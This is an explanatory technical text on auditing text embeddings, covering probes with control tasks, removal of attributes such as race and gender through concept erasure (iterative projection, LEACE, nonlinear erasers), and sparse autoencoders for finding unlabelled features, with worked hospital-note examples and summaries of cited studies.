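The expert can look for a direction instead, since a direction can represent a feature even when no single coordinate does. Such a direction is easy to find if somebody has already thought of the feature and labelled texts for it. One way is to take the average embedding of texts that mention a hospital and subtract the average embedding of texts that don't. Rotating the embeddings rotates this difference too, so each text keeps the same value along it.

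## Testing for and removing an attribute that has labels

Suppose a hospital predicts diagnoses from embeddings of patients' notes, and its auditor suspects that the embeddings encode gender. The hospital's records list each patient's gender, so every note already has a label, and the auditor can compute a direction for gender in seconds. Finding out whether the classifier uses gender takes more work, and removing gender without making the predicted diagnoses less accurate takes far more.

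### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a labelled attribute from embeddings. It is trained without changing the language model that produced the embeddings. The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect labelled texts, with equal numbers from each group if possible. If 70% of the patients are women, a probe that always answers "woman" is right 70% of the time, and that is the figure to beat.
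2. Set some of the texts aside for testing. All notes about one patient belong on the same side of the split, or the probe can score well by recognising patients.
3. Train a linear probe, usually logistic regression, and a non-linear one, usually a small neural network.
4. Train both again on a control task, which has the same inputs but random labels.
5. Report the accuracy on the held-out texts, with a margin of error, next to chance and the control task.

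A control task helps detect whether a probe is memorising answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced it for probes that predict a word's part of speech from its embedding in a sentence. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one in every sentence, so a probe could do well only by memorising the assignments. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

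| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that the embeddings encode grammar. Shrinking the probe to 10 hidden units barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective.

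This control needs inputs that recur, and whole texts rarely do. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) instead shuffles the real labels among the examples ten times and averages the scores. For text embeddings, the spread of those scores also gives an idea of how much a result can vary by chance. But shuffling won't show whether a probe predicts race by recognising the hospital. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. Its probes read a model's internal states at successive points in a chain of reasoning, and they could have scored well just by detecting each state's position. One control therefore gives all states at the same point the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels only among states at the same point. An auditor could do the same with hospitals. If a probe can learn a random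 label for each hospital, it can recognise hospitals. If a probe scores clearly better with the real race labels than with labels shuffled within each hospital, the embeddings reveal more about race than the hospital alone does.

A high score on random labels can be due to the embedding rather than the probe. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on a random task. Hewitt and Liang's labels depend on the word's identity, so an embedding that makes the word easy to identify also makes the control task easier.

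### Encoded, but not necessarily used

A successful probe shows that someone who has the embeddings could predict the attribute from them. It doesn't show that the diagnosis classifier uses the attribute. For example, suppose the embeddings have two coordinates, and the women's average minus the men's average is (2, 0). A probe with the weights (1, 0) can easily predict gender. But if the diagnosis classifier has the weights (0, 3), the average scores of women and men differ by 0·2 + 3·0 = 0. With the weights (0.5, 3), they would differ by 1.

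An auditor can do this calculation for any linear classifier by multiplying its weights by the difference between the groups' average embeddings. The result is the difference in average scores. Multiplying it by p(1 − p), where p is the share of texts with the attribute, gives the covariance that Zafar and colleagues limit during training. In the earlier example, half of the four texts had the attribute and the average scores were 0.25 and −0.25, so the covariance is 0.5 · 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.125, as before.

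A difference in scores between women and men doesn't prove that the model uses gender to make diagnoses either, because the difference may come from a symptom that is more common among women. A more direct test is to remove gender from the embeddings and measure how much the diagnoses change, but this works only if the removal leaves the other information in them unchanged.

Embeddings may still encode an attribute when a linear probe fails to predict it. Suppose the women's embeddings form two equal clusters, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the men's form two at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so logistic regression learns weights of zero and gives every text a probability of one half. A non-linear probe can multiply the two coordinates, and the product is positive for every woman and negative for every man. If that probe also failed, the result would only rule out similar probes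 trained on the same amount of data.

### Race in the embeddings of hospital notes

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) did an audit of this kind in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, using notes from a Boston hospital. They had an eight-billion-parameter Llama model summarise hospital stays, and tested whether the numbers it computed for a prompt revealed the patient's recorded race. The prompt contained the clinical notes but not the race field. Hospitals may keep such numbers for search or monitoring and guard them less strictly than the notes.

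The study compared two embeddings of each prompt, the last token's embedding and the mean over all tokens. It trained probes, a logistic regression and a small neural network, on 20,000 notes and tested them on 2,500 others, with equal numbers from five groups (White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and other), so random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20. No patient appeared in both the training and test sets.

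One attempted remedy was to tell the model in the prompt to stay neutral about demographics. This had almost no effect on the last-token embedding, where the non-linear probe scored 0.233 with this prompt and 0.236 with the standard one. The instruction did change the summaries. 46% of them contained words like "race" or "racial identity", up from 0.1%.

Removing race from the finished embeddings achieved little more. In a separate comparison, the linear probe scored 0.214 with nothing removed and between 0.205 and 0.214 after four removal methods, each deleting up to 100 directions. The non-linear probe scored between 0.212 and 0.218 throughout. Liu and colleagues conclude that removal after the fact isn't enough. But with 2,500 test notes, the margin of error is about 0.016 either way, which is too large to distinguish the methods from one another, or even clearly from chance.

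Liu and colleagues' own method, SurfaceLoRA, trains the language model itself. It adds a small set of adjustable weights and trains them so that the model writes good summaries. At the same time, it trains a second classifier to predict race from the last-token embedding and adjusts the added weights to make that classifier worse, a technique called gradient reversal. Liu and colleagues saved versions of the model during training and used separate validation notes to choose one. On the test notes, the linear probe scored 0.203 on the chosen version and the non-linear probe scored 0.206, both consistent with guessing.

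Summary quality fell only slightly. The chosen version scored 14.54 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording of a doctor's summary the model reproduces in the same order. Ordinary fine-tuning, which ran for longer, scored 14.90, and the margins of error overlap. However, the method is fragile. When training continued from step 1,200 to step 2,000, the linear probe's score rose back to 0.227. With 25 times as much pressure to remove race information, ROUGE-L fell to 7.24 and the probe still reached 0.228.

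Mean-pooled embeddings revealed far more about race. The linear probe scored about 0.32 on them even for the chosen version. When Liu and colleagues targeted the mean-pooled embedding in training instead, the best result on the validation notes was still 0.308. In the same audit for recorded gender, where guessing gives 0.50, training lowered the probe's accuracy on the last-token embedding from 0.769 to 0.700 but left it above 0.99 on the mean-pooled one. An audit therefore has to test the exact embedding that the classifier will receive. Part of the difficulty lies in the text, since a classifier given only the summaries predicted race with an accuracy of 0.298 for those written by doctors and 0.299 for those written by the chosen model.

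### Projecting out what a probe finds

Concept erasure changes embeddings so that no probe of a stated kind can predict a given attribute from them. The simplest version removes the direction that a linear probe has learned. If w is the list of the probe's weights, scaled to length 1, the new embedding is

x′ = x − (w·x)w

Every text now has the value 0 along w, so this probe gives them all the same score. A newly trained probe may still predict gender. Suppose the women's average is (1, 1), the men's is (−1, −1), and the first coordinate varies more than the second. The original probe then relies more on the second coordinate and learns w = (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out w moves the women's average to (1, 1) − 1.4·(0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12) and the men's to (−0.16, 0.12). The gap between the averages shrinks from 2.83 to 0.4, but a new probe can use the remaining difference.

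Iterative nullspace projection repeats the step until a newly trained probe does no better than chance. Each round trains a probe on the result of the previous round and projects out the directions that probe uses. With several groups, each probe has a list of weights per group, so each round can remove several directions. Liu and colleagues ran 20 rounds with five racial groups and removed 100 directions.

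Each round also removes whatever else lies along those directions. In the example with two coordinates, a second round would leave every embedding at (0, 0). Real embeddings have more dimensions, but they still lose more information with each round. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used the method to erase information about 18 parts of speech from the 768-dimensional embeddings of BERT, an older language model. After 20 rounds it had removed 360 dimensions, and a probe could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

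### Erasing an attribute in one step

Belrose and colleagues avoid the repetition by working with the groups' averages instead of a probe's weights. They prove that linear probes can't learn anything about an attribute exactly when every group has the same average embedding. Their method, least-squares concept erasure or LEACE, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible average squared change to the embeddings, among all methods that only multiply and add. The formula is

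r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all embeddings. W is the same whitening step as in independent component analysis. P keeps only the part that varies together with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. Subtracting the result from x removes that part. With two groups, the formula becomes

r(x) = x − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] · d

where d is the difference between the two averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. The fraction estimates how much of d the text contains, giving less weight to coordinates that vary a lot. LEACE then subtracts that much of d.

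In the example, d is (2, 2) and μ is (0, 0). If the two groups are of equal size and, over all texts, the coordinates are uncorrelated with variances of 4 and 3, LEACE subtracts (3x₁ + 4x₂)/7 from both coordinates. A text at (3, −0.5) moves to (2, −1.5). The women's average, (1, 1), and the men's average both move to (0, 0), so a single step removes the difference between the averages that remained after projecting out w. LEACE always removes one dimension for two groups, and it removed 17 for the 18 parts of speech.

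After erasure, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss on the data used to fit the eraser than one that gives every text the same prediction. Belrose and colleagues proved this for convex losses, including that of logistic regression. A linear probe's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average embedding. Erasure makes the groups' average embeddings equal, so their average scores are equal too. With a convex loss, spreading a group's scores around their average can't lower the group's average loss, so the probe can't do better than giving every text the average score.

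The guarantee has limits that are easy to overlook.

- It covers only the fitting data. On new texts the groups' averages will differ slightly. As He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a chance-level result from a linear probe on the fitting data holds by construction, so it is no evidence about new data.
- It concerns the loss and not the accuracy. In the example with four clusters, the averages are already equal, so LEACE would change nothing. But the linear rule "woman if x₁ + x₂ is above 1" picks out one of the women's clusters and is right about 75% of the texts. Logistic regression never finds this rule, because its loss is lowest with weights of zero.
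- It doesn't cover non-linear probes, which can separate the four clusters completely.

Belrose and colleagues tested the method on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. After erasure, logistic regression could predict gender from BERT's embeddings no better than by guessing. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between genders in how often the classifier recognised a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the profession classifier on the erased embeddings, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap grew back to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement in fairness. Retraining had a similar effect in the word table, where it moved weight from the deleted column for "gay" onto "couple".

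Because LEACE changes so little, it also gives a better test of whether a model uses what a probe finds. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how well the model could still fill in missing words. Linear probes for parts of speech do best in the early layers, but erasure did little harm before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. With iterative nullspace projection, the harm peaked at layer 6, but that method removed 360 dimensions, so the harm cannot be attributed to the loss of part-of-speech information alone.

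In a similar test on a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, erasing parts of speech at every layer with LEACE raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older linear eraser, which ignores the correlations between coordinates, raised the loss to 3.24. Someone who had only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

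### What non-linear probes still recover

The methods so far make the groups' averages equal, but the groups can still differ in other ways. In the four clusters, a text's nearest neighbours all belong to its own cluster and so share its gender. A nearest-neighbour classifier could therefore recover every text's gender even though the linear guarantee holds.

Real text embeddings have this weakness too. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) applied earlier erasers, some of them non-linear, to BERT embeddings of biographies and tweets, and then trained several kinds of non-linear probe. The attribute to be erased was gender for the biographies and race for the tweets, with the writer's dialect as a proxy for race. Even after the best of the earlier methods, a probe could predict gender or race 8 to 14 percentage points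 more accurately than chance. In plots of what a probe had learned from the biographies, men and women in the same profession still formed separate groups.

Newer erasers try to make the whole distribution of embeddings the same for every group. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) search for a projection that makes the groups as hard to tell apart as possible. They can run LEACE first, because nearly matching the distributions may still leave a small difference in their averages. Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, trains a series of networks that each weaken the embeddings' remaining dependence on the attribute a little further. It reduced their probes' accuracy to roughly chance.

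*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses two networks. The first turns the embedding into an erased version, and the second rebuilds the original from that version and the gender label. Since the second network receives the gender separately, the erased version doesn't need to contain it, and a penalty discourages any remaining dependence on gender. When gender could be predicted from erased BERT embeddings of biographies with about 56% accuracy, roughly chance, profession could still be predicted with about 74% accuracy. At a similar level of erasure, profession accuracy with Obliviator was 56%, or 61% when it could also use the profession labels.

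LEACE provides a guarantee for a finished eraser, but none of these methods does. Simai and colleagues prove that their erasure is complete if the rebuilding is perfect and the erased version is fully independent of gender, but real training only approximates both conditions. Their theory also assumes that gender is independent of everything else in the text. Belrose and colleagues suspect that protecting embeddings against every non-linear probe would destroy them, unless the person doing it knows in detail how the data was generated. An auditor can therefore report which probes failed to detect the attribute and on how much data, but can't guarantee that it is gone.

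### Damage to features the classifier needs

Erasure does the least harm when the attribute has little to do with the task. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to erase information about language from embeddings of Swiss court case summaries in German, French and Italian. Searches using a summary in one language then found its counterpart in another language more often, except in one comparison where the search was already perfect. According to the study, the eraser may still have removed something that other tasks need.

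Unintended features are often correlated with the ones a classifier should use. In a chest X-ray study by He and colleagues, the task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide is whether the patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for it. Their experiments use image embeddings, but the algebra is the same for text. Suppose half of the patients have a tube, and 80% of those with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of those without one. Suppose also that the first coordinate of the embedding is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 for a tube and 0 otherwise. LEACE sets the second coordinate to 0.5 for everyone and also changes the first.

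| Patient | Share of patients | First coordinate before | First coordinate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, tube | 40% | 1 | 0.7 |
| Collapsed lung, no tube | 10% | 1 | 1.3 |
| Healthy lung, tube | 10% | 0 | −0.3 |
| Healthy lung, no tube | 40% | 0 | 0.3 |

The average is now 0.5 with or without a tube, as LEACE guarantees. But the two largest groups, which make up 80% of the patients, used to be 1 apart and are now only 0.4 apart. With the noise of real embeddings, a classifier would confuse them more often. Among patients with a collapsed lung, 0.7 still means a tube and 1.3 means none, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell from the value whether a patient has a tube.

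He and colleagues prove that a linear eraser can't avoid this choice. Suppose a score reveals nothing on average about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Its average then depends only on the diagnosis, say m₁ for a collapsed lung and m₀ for a healthy one. The difference between patients with and without a tube is

(0.8 − 0.2)·(m₁ − m₀)

This is zero only if m₁ equals m₀, in which case the score no longer helps with the diagnosis. When the task and the attribute are correlated, a linear eraser must therefore either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the attribute detectable among texts with the same task label. This may also help explain why the fairness gap grew back in the biographies, since LEACE makes men's and women's average scores equal overall but not within each profession.

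He and colleagues tested four general image models on 85 pairs of facial attributes. In all four, they could still detect the attribute among images with the same task label after applying LEACE. They propose a version that removes only the difference within each diagnosis. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE. This version still allows the tube to be predicted from the diagnosis, and a guess from the diagnosis alone would be right 80% of the time in this data. It would therefore not meet Adler and colleagues' standard, under which nobody can predict the attribute at all.

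The damage also depends on the embedding. Akbari and colleagues could remove gender from biography embeddings made with DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter model with little loss of profession accuracy, provided the eraser could also use the profession labels. The loss was larger with BERT. They conclude that some of the loss comes from how a particular model mixes the two features rather than from a real-world link between them. An unbalanced sample makes the loss worse. When they used a sample with 80% of the happy tweets in one dialect and 80% of the sad ones in the other, erasing the dialect harmed mood prediction more.

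### Training against a known confound

An earlier approach keeps the attribute out while the network that reads the text is still being trained. In *Topics to Avoid*, Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to identify a writer's native language from posts in English. Choosing among ten languages, it was right on 52.5% of posts from forums about Europe but only 25.7% of posts from other forums. It had learned topics instead of style, and the words most typical of Finnish writers included "helsinki", "nokia" and "sauna". Such a topic is a confound, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons the developers don't want the classifier to rely on.

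Their method alternates between two stages. In one, an adversary learns to predict the topics from the network's internal representation of a text. In the other, the network learns to identify the native language while making the adversary's predictions uninformative. At first, the adversary could only guess after each round, but with more training it could predict the topics again, because the network had stored them in a different form. Kumar and colleagues therefore kept all the earlier adversaries and trained the network against a randomly chosen one at each step.

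On English essays by native speakers of eleven languages, this version identified the writer's native language 60.4% of the time when the essay question had not appeared in training. A logistic regression using only style features was right 50.9% of the time, and gradient reversal 13.6%, not far above the 9% expected from guessing. This poor result is consistent with Liu and colleagues' later study, which found gradient reversal fragile. Both this version and gradient reversal require training the language model, so developers who buy finished embeddings from a provider cannot use them.

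Kumar and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that developers know all the confounds in advance and have labels for them. To avoid needing labels, they calculated which words were most strongly associated with each native language and treated those words as topics. But somebody still had to read the list and decide that "sauna" was a confound. The same calculation on toxic comments would pick out "idiot", which a toxicity classifier ought to use.

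### One set of labels for each attribute

Every eraser in this section needs labels for the attribute it removes. Simai and colleagues' method still needs gender labels, though it can work without profession labels. Collecting labels for a sensitive attribute may itself be a problem, since many organisations avoid recording race. Collecting enough labels for a rare feature may take tens of thousands of texts, as in Wu and colleagues' calculation. Each additional attribute needs its own probes and an eraser that covers it. Liu and colleagues describe protecting several attributes at once as an open problem.

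An expert reading a word table can come across a column like "gay" without having suspected it. A probe tests only for the attribute in its labels. An auditor who has tested the hospital's embeddings for gender, race and age, and erased all three, still doesn't know whether the diagnoses depend on the appointment date.

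## Listing what an embedding encodes without labels

To discover something like the appointment date, the hospital needs a method that finds features nobody has thought of. The main candidate is the sparse autoencoder, which converts each embedding into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. It learns from embeddings alone, without labels for any attribute. A language model then reads texts in which a given entry is active (above zero) and proposes a name for that entry. The result resembles the old word table, with thousands of named columns that are mostly empty for any one text. SPINE did something similar for word vectors, and *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018) extended the idea to sentences, making the numbers much easier to interpret with a moderate loss of quality.

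### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an embedding

The encoder turns an embedding x into the long list a, and the decoder turns a back into an approximate copy of x:

a = ReLU(Ex + b), x̂ = Da + c

E and D are matrices of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Each column of D is a direction in the space of embeddings, so the copy is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its entry in a. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise a loss, which *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives in its usual form:

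loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|)

The squared distance between x and x̂ measures the copy's error. The rest of the loss is the L1 penalty used in the lasso. The penalty applies to the new list, not to the embedding's own coordinates, so E and D can rotate with the embeddings and the rotation makes no difference. The list is longer than the embedding so that features in superposition can each have an entry.

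Suppose the embedding of a patient's note has two coordinates and stores five features along the directions of the pentagon. Suppose also that training has found those directions, which form the rows of E and the columns of D, and that every number in b is −0.31 and c is zero. The note "chest pain, sent home from the hospital" has two of the features, each at strength 1, so its embedding is the sum of their directions, (0.31, 0.95) + (−0.81, 0.59) = (−0.50, 1.54).

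| Entry | Embedding measured along the entry's direction | After subtracting 0.31 and applying the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A, patient's gender | −0.50 | 0 |
| B, chest pain | 1.31 | 1 |
| C, mentions a hospital | 1.31 | 1 |
| D | −0.50 | 0 |
| E | −1.62 | 0 |

The decoder adds the directions of the two active entries and recovers (−0.50, 1.54) exactly. The expert now sees "chest pain" and "mentions a hospital" instead of two unnamed numbers.

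Other notes are copied less accurately. As in the toy model, a feature that occurs alone shrinks to 0.69, so the copy of a note with only "chest pain" is too short. L1 penalties cause the same shrinkage in real autoencoders, because they grow with the size of the entries. Interference can also make the list wrong. For a note with "chest pain" and feature E, the only active entry is the patient's gender, so the list includes a feature the note doesn't have and omits both features it does have.

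O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid the shrinkage with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero, so they need no penalty on size. They used 1,536-coordinate OpenAI embeddings of 272,000 astrophysics and 153,000 computer science abstracts. Their smallest main autoencoder had 3,072 entries, with 16 active for each abstract, and their largest had 9,216, with 64 active. An entry that never makes the top k gets no training signal and stays useless. To prevent this, they added a loss term that trains these dead entries to reconstruct what the active ones missed, and no entry was dead at the end.

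### Naming the entries

At this point each entry has a direction but no label. O'Neill and colleagues gave GPT-4o the five abstracts with the highest values on an entry, along with random abstracts for which the entry was zero, and had it write a label for what only the five had in common. They then gave GPT-4o-mini the label and six other abstracts, one at a time, three of which activated the entry. For each abstract, the model output a confidence rating from −1 to +1 that the entry was active. The label's score is the correlation between these ratings and whether the entry was actually active. Median scores were between 0.85 and 0.98 for astrophysics and between 0.65 and 0.71 for computer science. Scores were lower for the larger autoencoders, whose entries are more specific.

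A label can pass a test like this and still be much too broad. Suppose an entry is active only in texts about heart surgery, which make up 1% of all texts, and its label is "heart disease", which fits those texts and another 2%. A random text in which the entry is zero has only a 2% chance of fitting the label, so the smaller model can get all six texts right about 94% of the time. Yet the entry is zero in two thirds of the texts that the label describes. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, therefore ask for hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the active ones but lack the property. Here, these would be texts about heart disease without surgery. An expert can also test such texts by hand. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*,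 describe a tool that shows the passages where an entry is active and lets the user type in a new text to see whether it activates the entry too.

An accurate label may also fit many other entries. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that the usual tests check only whether a label fits its entry, not whether it distinguishes that entry from others. An expert who looks up the one entry labelled "hospital" may miss several others that also respond to hospitals.

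Many published labels are wrong. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, inspected 200 random entries from an autoencoder with about 262,000 entries, trained on a middle layer of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. For 155 of them, the most strongly activating passages had no recognisable pattern. Of the other 45, 22 lacked an accurate label and 23 (11.5% of the sample) had one.

This result is far worse than O'Neill and colleagues', but the Gemma autoencoder has nearly 30 times as many entries as their largest, covers all kinds of text, and works on single tokens. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure*, a workshop paper, likewise found higher interpretability scores for autoencoders on text embeddings than for those on a language model's internal states. The method of checking may matter as much. Meng and colleagues first asked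 whether an entry had any pattern at all, while a correlation over six texts can be high by chance.

### Explaining an entry from its direction alone

Labelling from examples requires running a large collection of texts through the model for every new autoencoder. Meng and colleagues tried to avoid this by adding an entry's direction to a language model's hidden states (the lists of numbers it passes from layer to layer) while the model processes a fixed prompt ending in "The target concept is:". Fine-tuning on labelled entries trains the later layers to complete the sentence with a description of the entry.

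A 27-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 48,000 entries gave descriptions that agreed with the existing labels for 52%, 81% and 56% of new entries in three test sets. Without fine-tuning, agreement was below 3%. For one entry, the published label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the model's description was "forever", the word on which that entry is consistently highest. These rates probably overstate the method's accuracy. The test sets contain only entries whose labels had passed a quality filter, which excludes the many entries with no clear pattern, and the judge counted broader, narrower and closely associated descriptions as agreement.

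In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiply an entry's direction by the matrix that a language model uses to score possible next tokens, then look at the ten tokens whose scores the direction raises most. This requires neither texts nor a second model. For one entry, the tokens included "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". In two Gemma-2 models, 24% and 26% of the entries pointed to a coherent group of tokens, averaged over layers. These shares are rough estimates because they depend on three thresholds, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer after manual inspection. In at least 88% of pairs, switching off an entry with a coherent group changed the score of its top token more than switching off a comparable entry did. Most of the other entries had no such group, and Liu and Deng suggest that some of them serve other functions inside the model,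 such as directing attention.

### Which numbers the autoencoder needs

The method in O'Neill and colleagues' study needs only finished embeddings and the texts they came from, so a developer who buys embeddings from a provider can use it without seeing the provider's model. It needs no labels, but it does need a lot of text, so a hospital with a few thousand notes would have to add similar texts from elsewhere. The two collections of abstracts came from narrow fields, and O'Neill and colleagues estimate that general text would need at least two to three times as many entries.

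Most autoencoders learn instead from a language model's hidden states, one token at a time. Training or using one requires a model with open weights, but labeled autoencoders are already available for several such models. If a classifier's embedding is a hidden state, as in Wu and colleagues' work, a developer can apply the autoencoder for that layer directly to it. For a mean-pooled embedding, the developer can run the encoder on each token's hidden state and average the resulting lists. Since the decoder only multiplies and adds, the averaged list decodes to the average of the decoder's copies of those hidden states, so it describes the mean-pooled embedding.

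Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a token-level autoencoder for a different purpose, which is to find out what a collection of texts contains, regardless of which model wrote or will process them. They run each text through Llama 3.3 70B, pass the hidden states after layer 50 through the autoencoder, and apply max pooling, which keeps each entry's highest value across the tokens. A single mention of a hospital in a long note then counts in full, but so does a single false activation. An entry that is wrongly active on one token in a thousand will be wrongly active somewhere in about 39% of 500-token texts.

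Such a list describes Llama's internal representation of the text, and the embedding that a classifier receives may encode less or more. Jiang and colleagues tested how well a classifier could predict whether an entry is active from an ordinary embedding of the same text. The classifier predicted some entries well and others poorly. Very general properties, such as grammatical ones, and very specific properties seemed harder to predict. In effect, this test is thousands of probes whose labels came from the autoencoder instead of from people. A hospital could run it on its own embeddings to see which entries they reflect.

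### Searching the training data for unwanted links

The autoencoder that Jiang and colleagues used, built by the company Goodfire from a million chatbot conversations, has 65,536 entries, of which 61,521 have labels. To find links between features, they calculate how often two entries are active in the same text, compared with chance:

NPMI = log[p(i, j) / (p(i)·p(j))] / (−log p(i, j))

Here p(i) is the share of texts in which entry i is active, and p(i, j) is the share in which both entries are. NPMI is 0 if the entries occur together only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose that in 1,000 texts, "Croatian" is active in 12, "emoji" in 20, and both in 10. By chance, they would occur together in 0.24 texts on average, and the NPMI is 0.81. With 61,521 entries there are about 1.9 billion pairs, and many of the strongest links are trivial, such as "dog"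 and "pet". Jiang and colleagues therefore keep only pairs with a high NPMI whose labels have different meanings.

Jiang and colleagues first tested this on links they had planted. To 990 ordinary texts they added ten written by a language model, for example in Croatian with many emojis, or about baseball rules in slang. The planted pairs appeared among the candidates each time. As a baseline, they gave a language model the texts and asked for surprising links, but its answers depended on the order of the texts. In a larger test with 1% planted texts, it found the slang in all ten batches of 1,000 texts but the emojis in Croatian in only one. The comparison somewhat favors the autoencoder, because Jiang and colleagues knew what they had planted and could pick out the relevant pairs with keywords such as "slavic" and "emoji". Someone without that knowledge has to read through the candidates.

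The method also found links that nobody had planted. In 5,000 internet comments from CivilComments, a collection often used to train toxicity classifiers, entries for offensive language occurred together with entries for race, gender and religion. A language model that reread the comments confirmed most of these links. Perspective learned to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity from links of this kind. A developer who sees them before training can add harmless comments about the same groups, or plan tests for them, before users report the fault.

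Another case shows that models do pick up such links. In the training data of Tulu 3, an open chatbot model, entries for mathematics, lists and formulas in the questions were correlated with an entry for "hope" in the answers, because many answers to mathematics problems included the sentence "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues then wrote new problems and found that Tulu 3 had learned to add the sentence to its answers, especially when a problem had several parts and a named character. Tulu 3 also added it to answers to some programming problems, while the similar Llama model they tested for comparison never added it.

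For a classifier, comparing categories may be more useful than comparing pairs of entries. The developer calculates how often each entry is active in the texts of one category and subtracts how often it is active in the others. Jiang and colleagues tested this on film descriptions sorted by genre and on chatbot answers rewritten in different tones. A language model scored from 0 to 1 how well the top five entries matched the known difference. The entries averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. GPT-5, asked to describe the main difference, scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones, so the autoencoder has no clear advantage in quality for a single comparison.

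The autoencoder method's advantage is that it is cheaper, because one pass over the texts serves every later comparison. When Jiang and colleagues compared the answers of several chatbots, it used 3.5 million tokens, while methods based only on a language model used 25 to 28 million. When they compared two chatbots, the figures were 0.7 million and 1.3 to 1.7 million. They describe the autoencoder method as 2 to 8 times cheaper, although token prices vary between models.

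The hospital could compare its notes by diagnosis in this way. It would notice, for example, if an entry for dates were active in 40% of the notes for one disease and 10% of the other notes. But testing 61,521 entries with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 615 by chance, so the hospital should repeat the comparison on notes it has set aside. Although an autoencoder can fill in missing labels, rare features remain hard to measure when there are too few notes. In 5,000 notes, a feature that occurs in 1% of them appears 50 times, well short of the 384 in Wu and colleagues' calculation.

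### A different list from each training run

Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce different lists. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 entries, on the same hidden states of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. They counted an entry as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to the entry's own. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the entries were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

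| Autoencoder | Active entries per token | Variance explained | Stable entries | Unstable entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| A learned threshold for each entry | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 penalty gives by far the most reproducible list but the least accurate copies. Longer training helps only up to a point, since about 8% of the top-k entries were still unstable with ten times as much data as in the main experiment.

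Unstable entries contribute less to the copy than stable ones, and they tend to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. As a group, they still cover much the same part of the space in every run, but each run divides it up differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with invented data that had 100 known features, 20 of which shared a single plane. The entries for the other 80 reappeared nearly every time, but those for the 20 only about a quarter of the time. This is the rotation problem on a smaller scale, since nothing in the data favours one set of axes within the plane.

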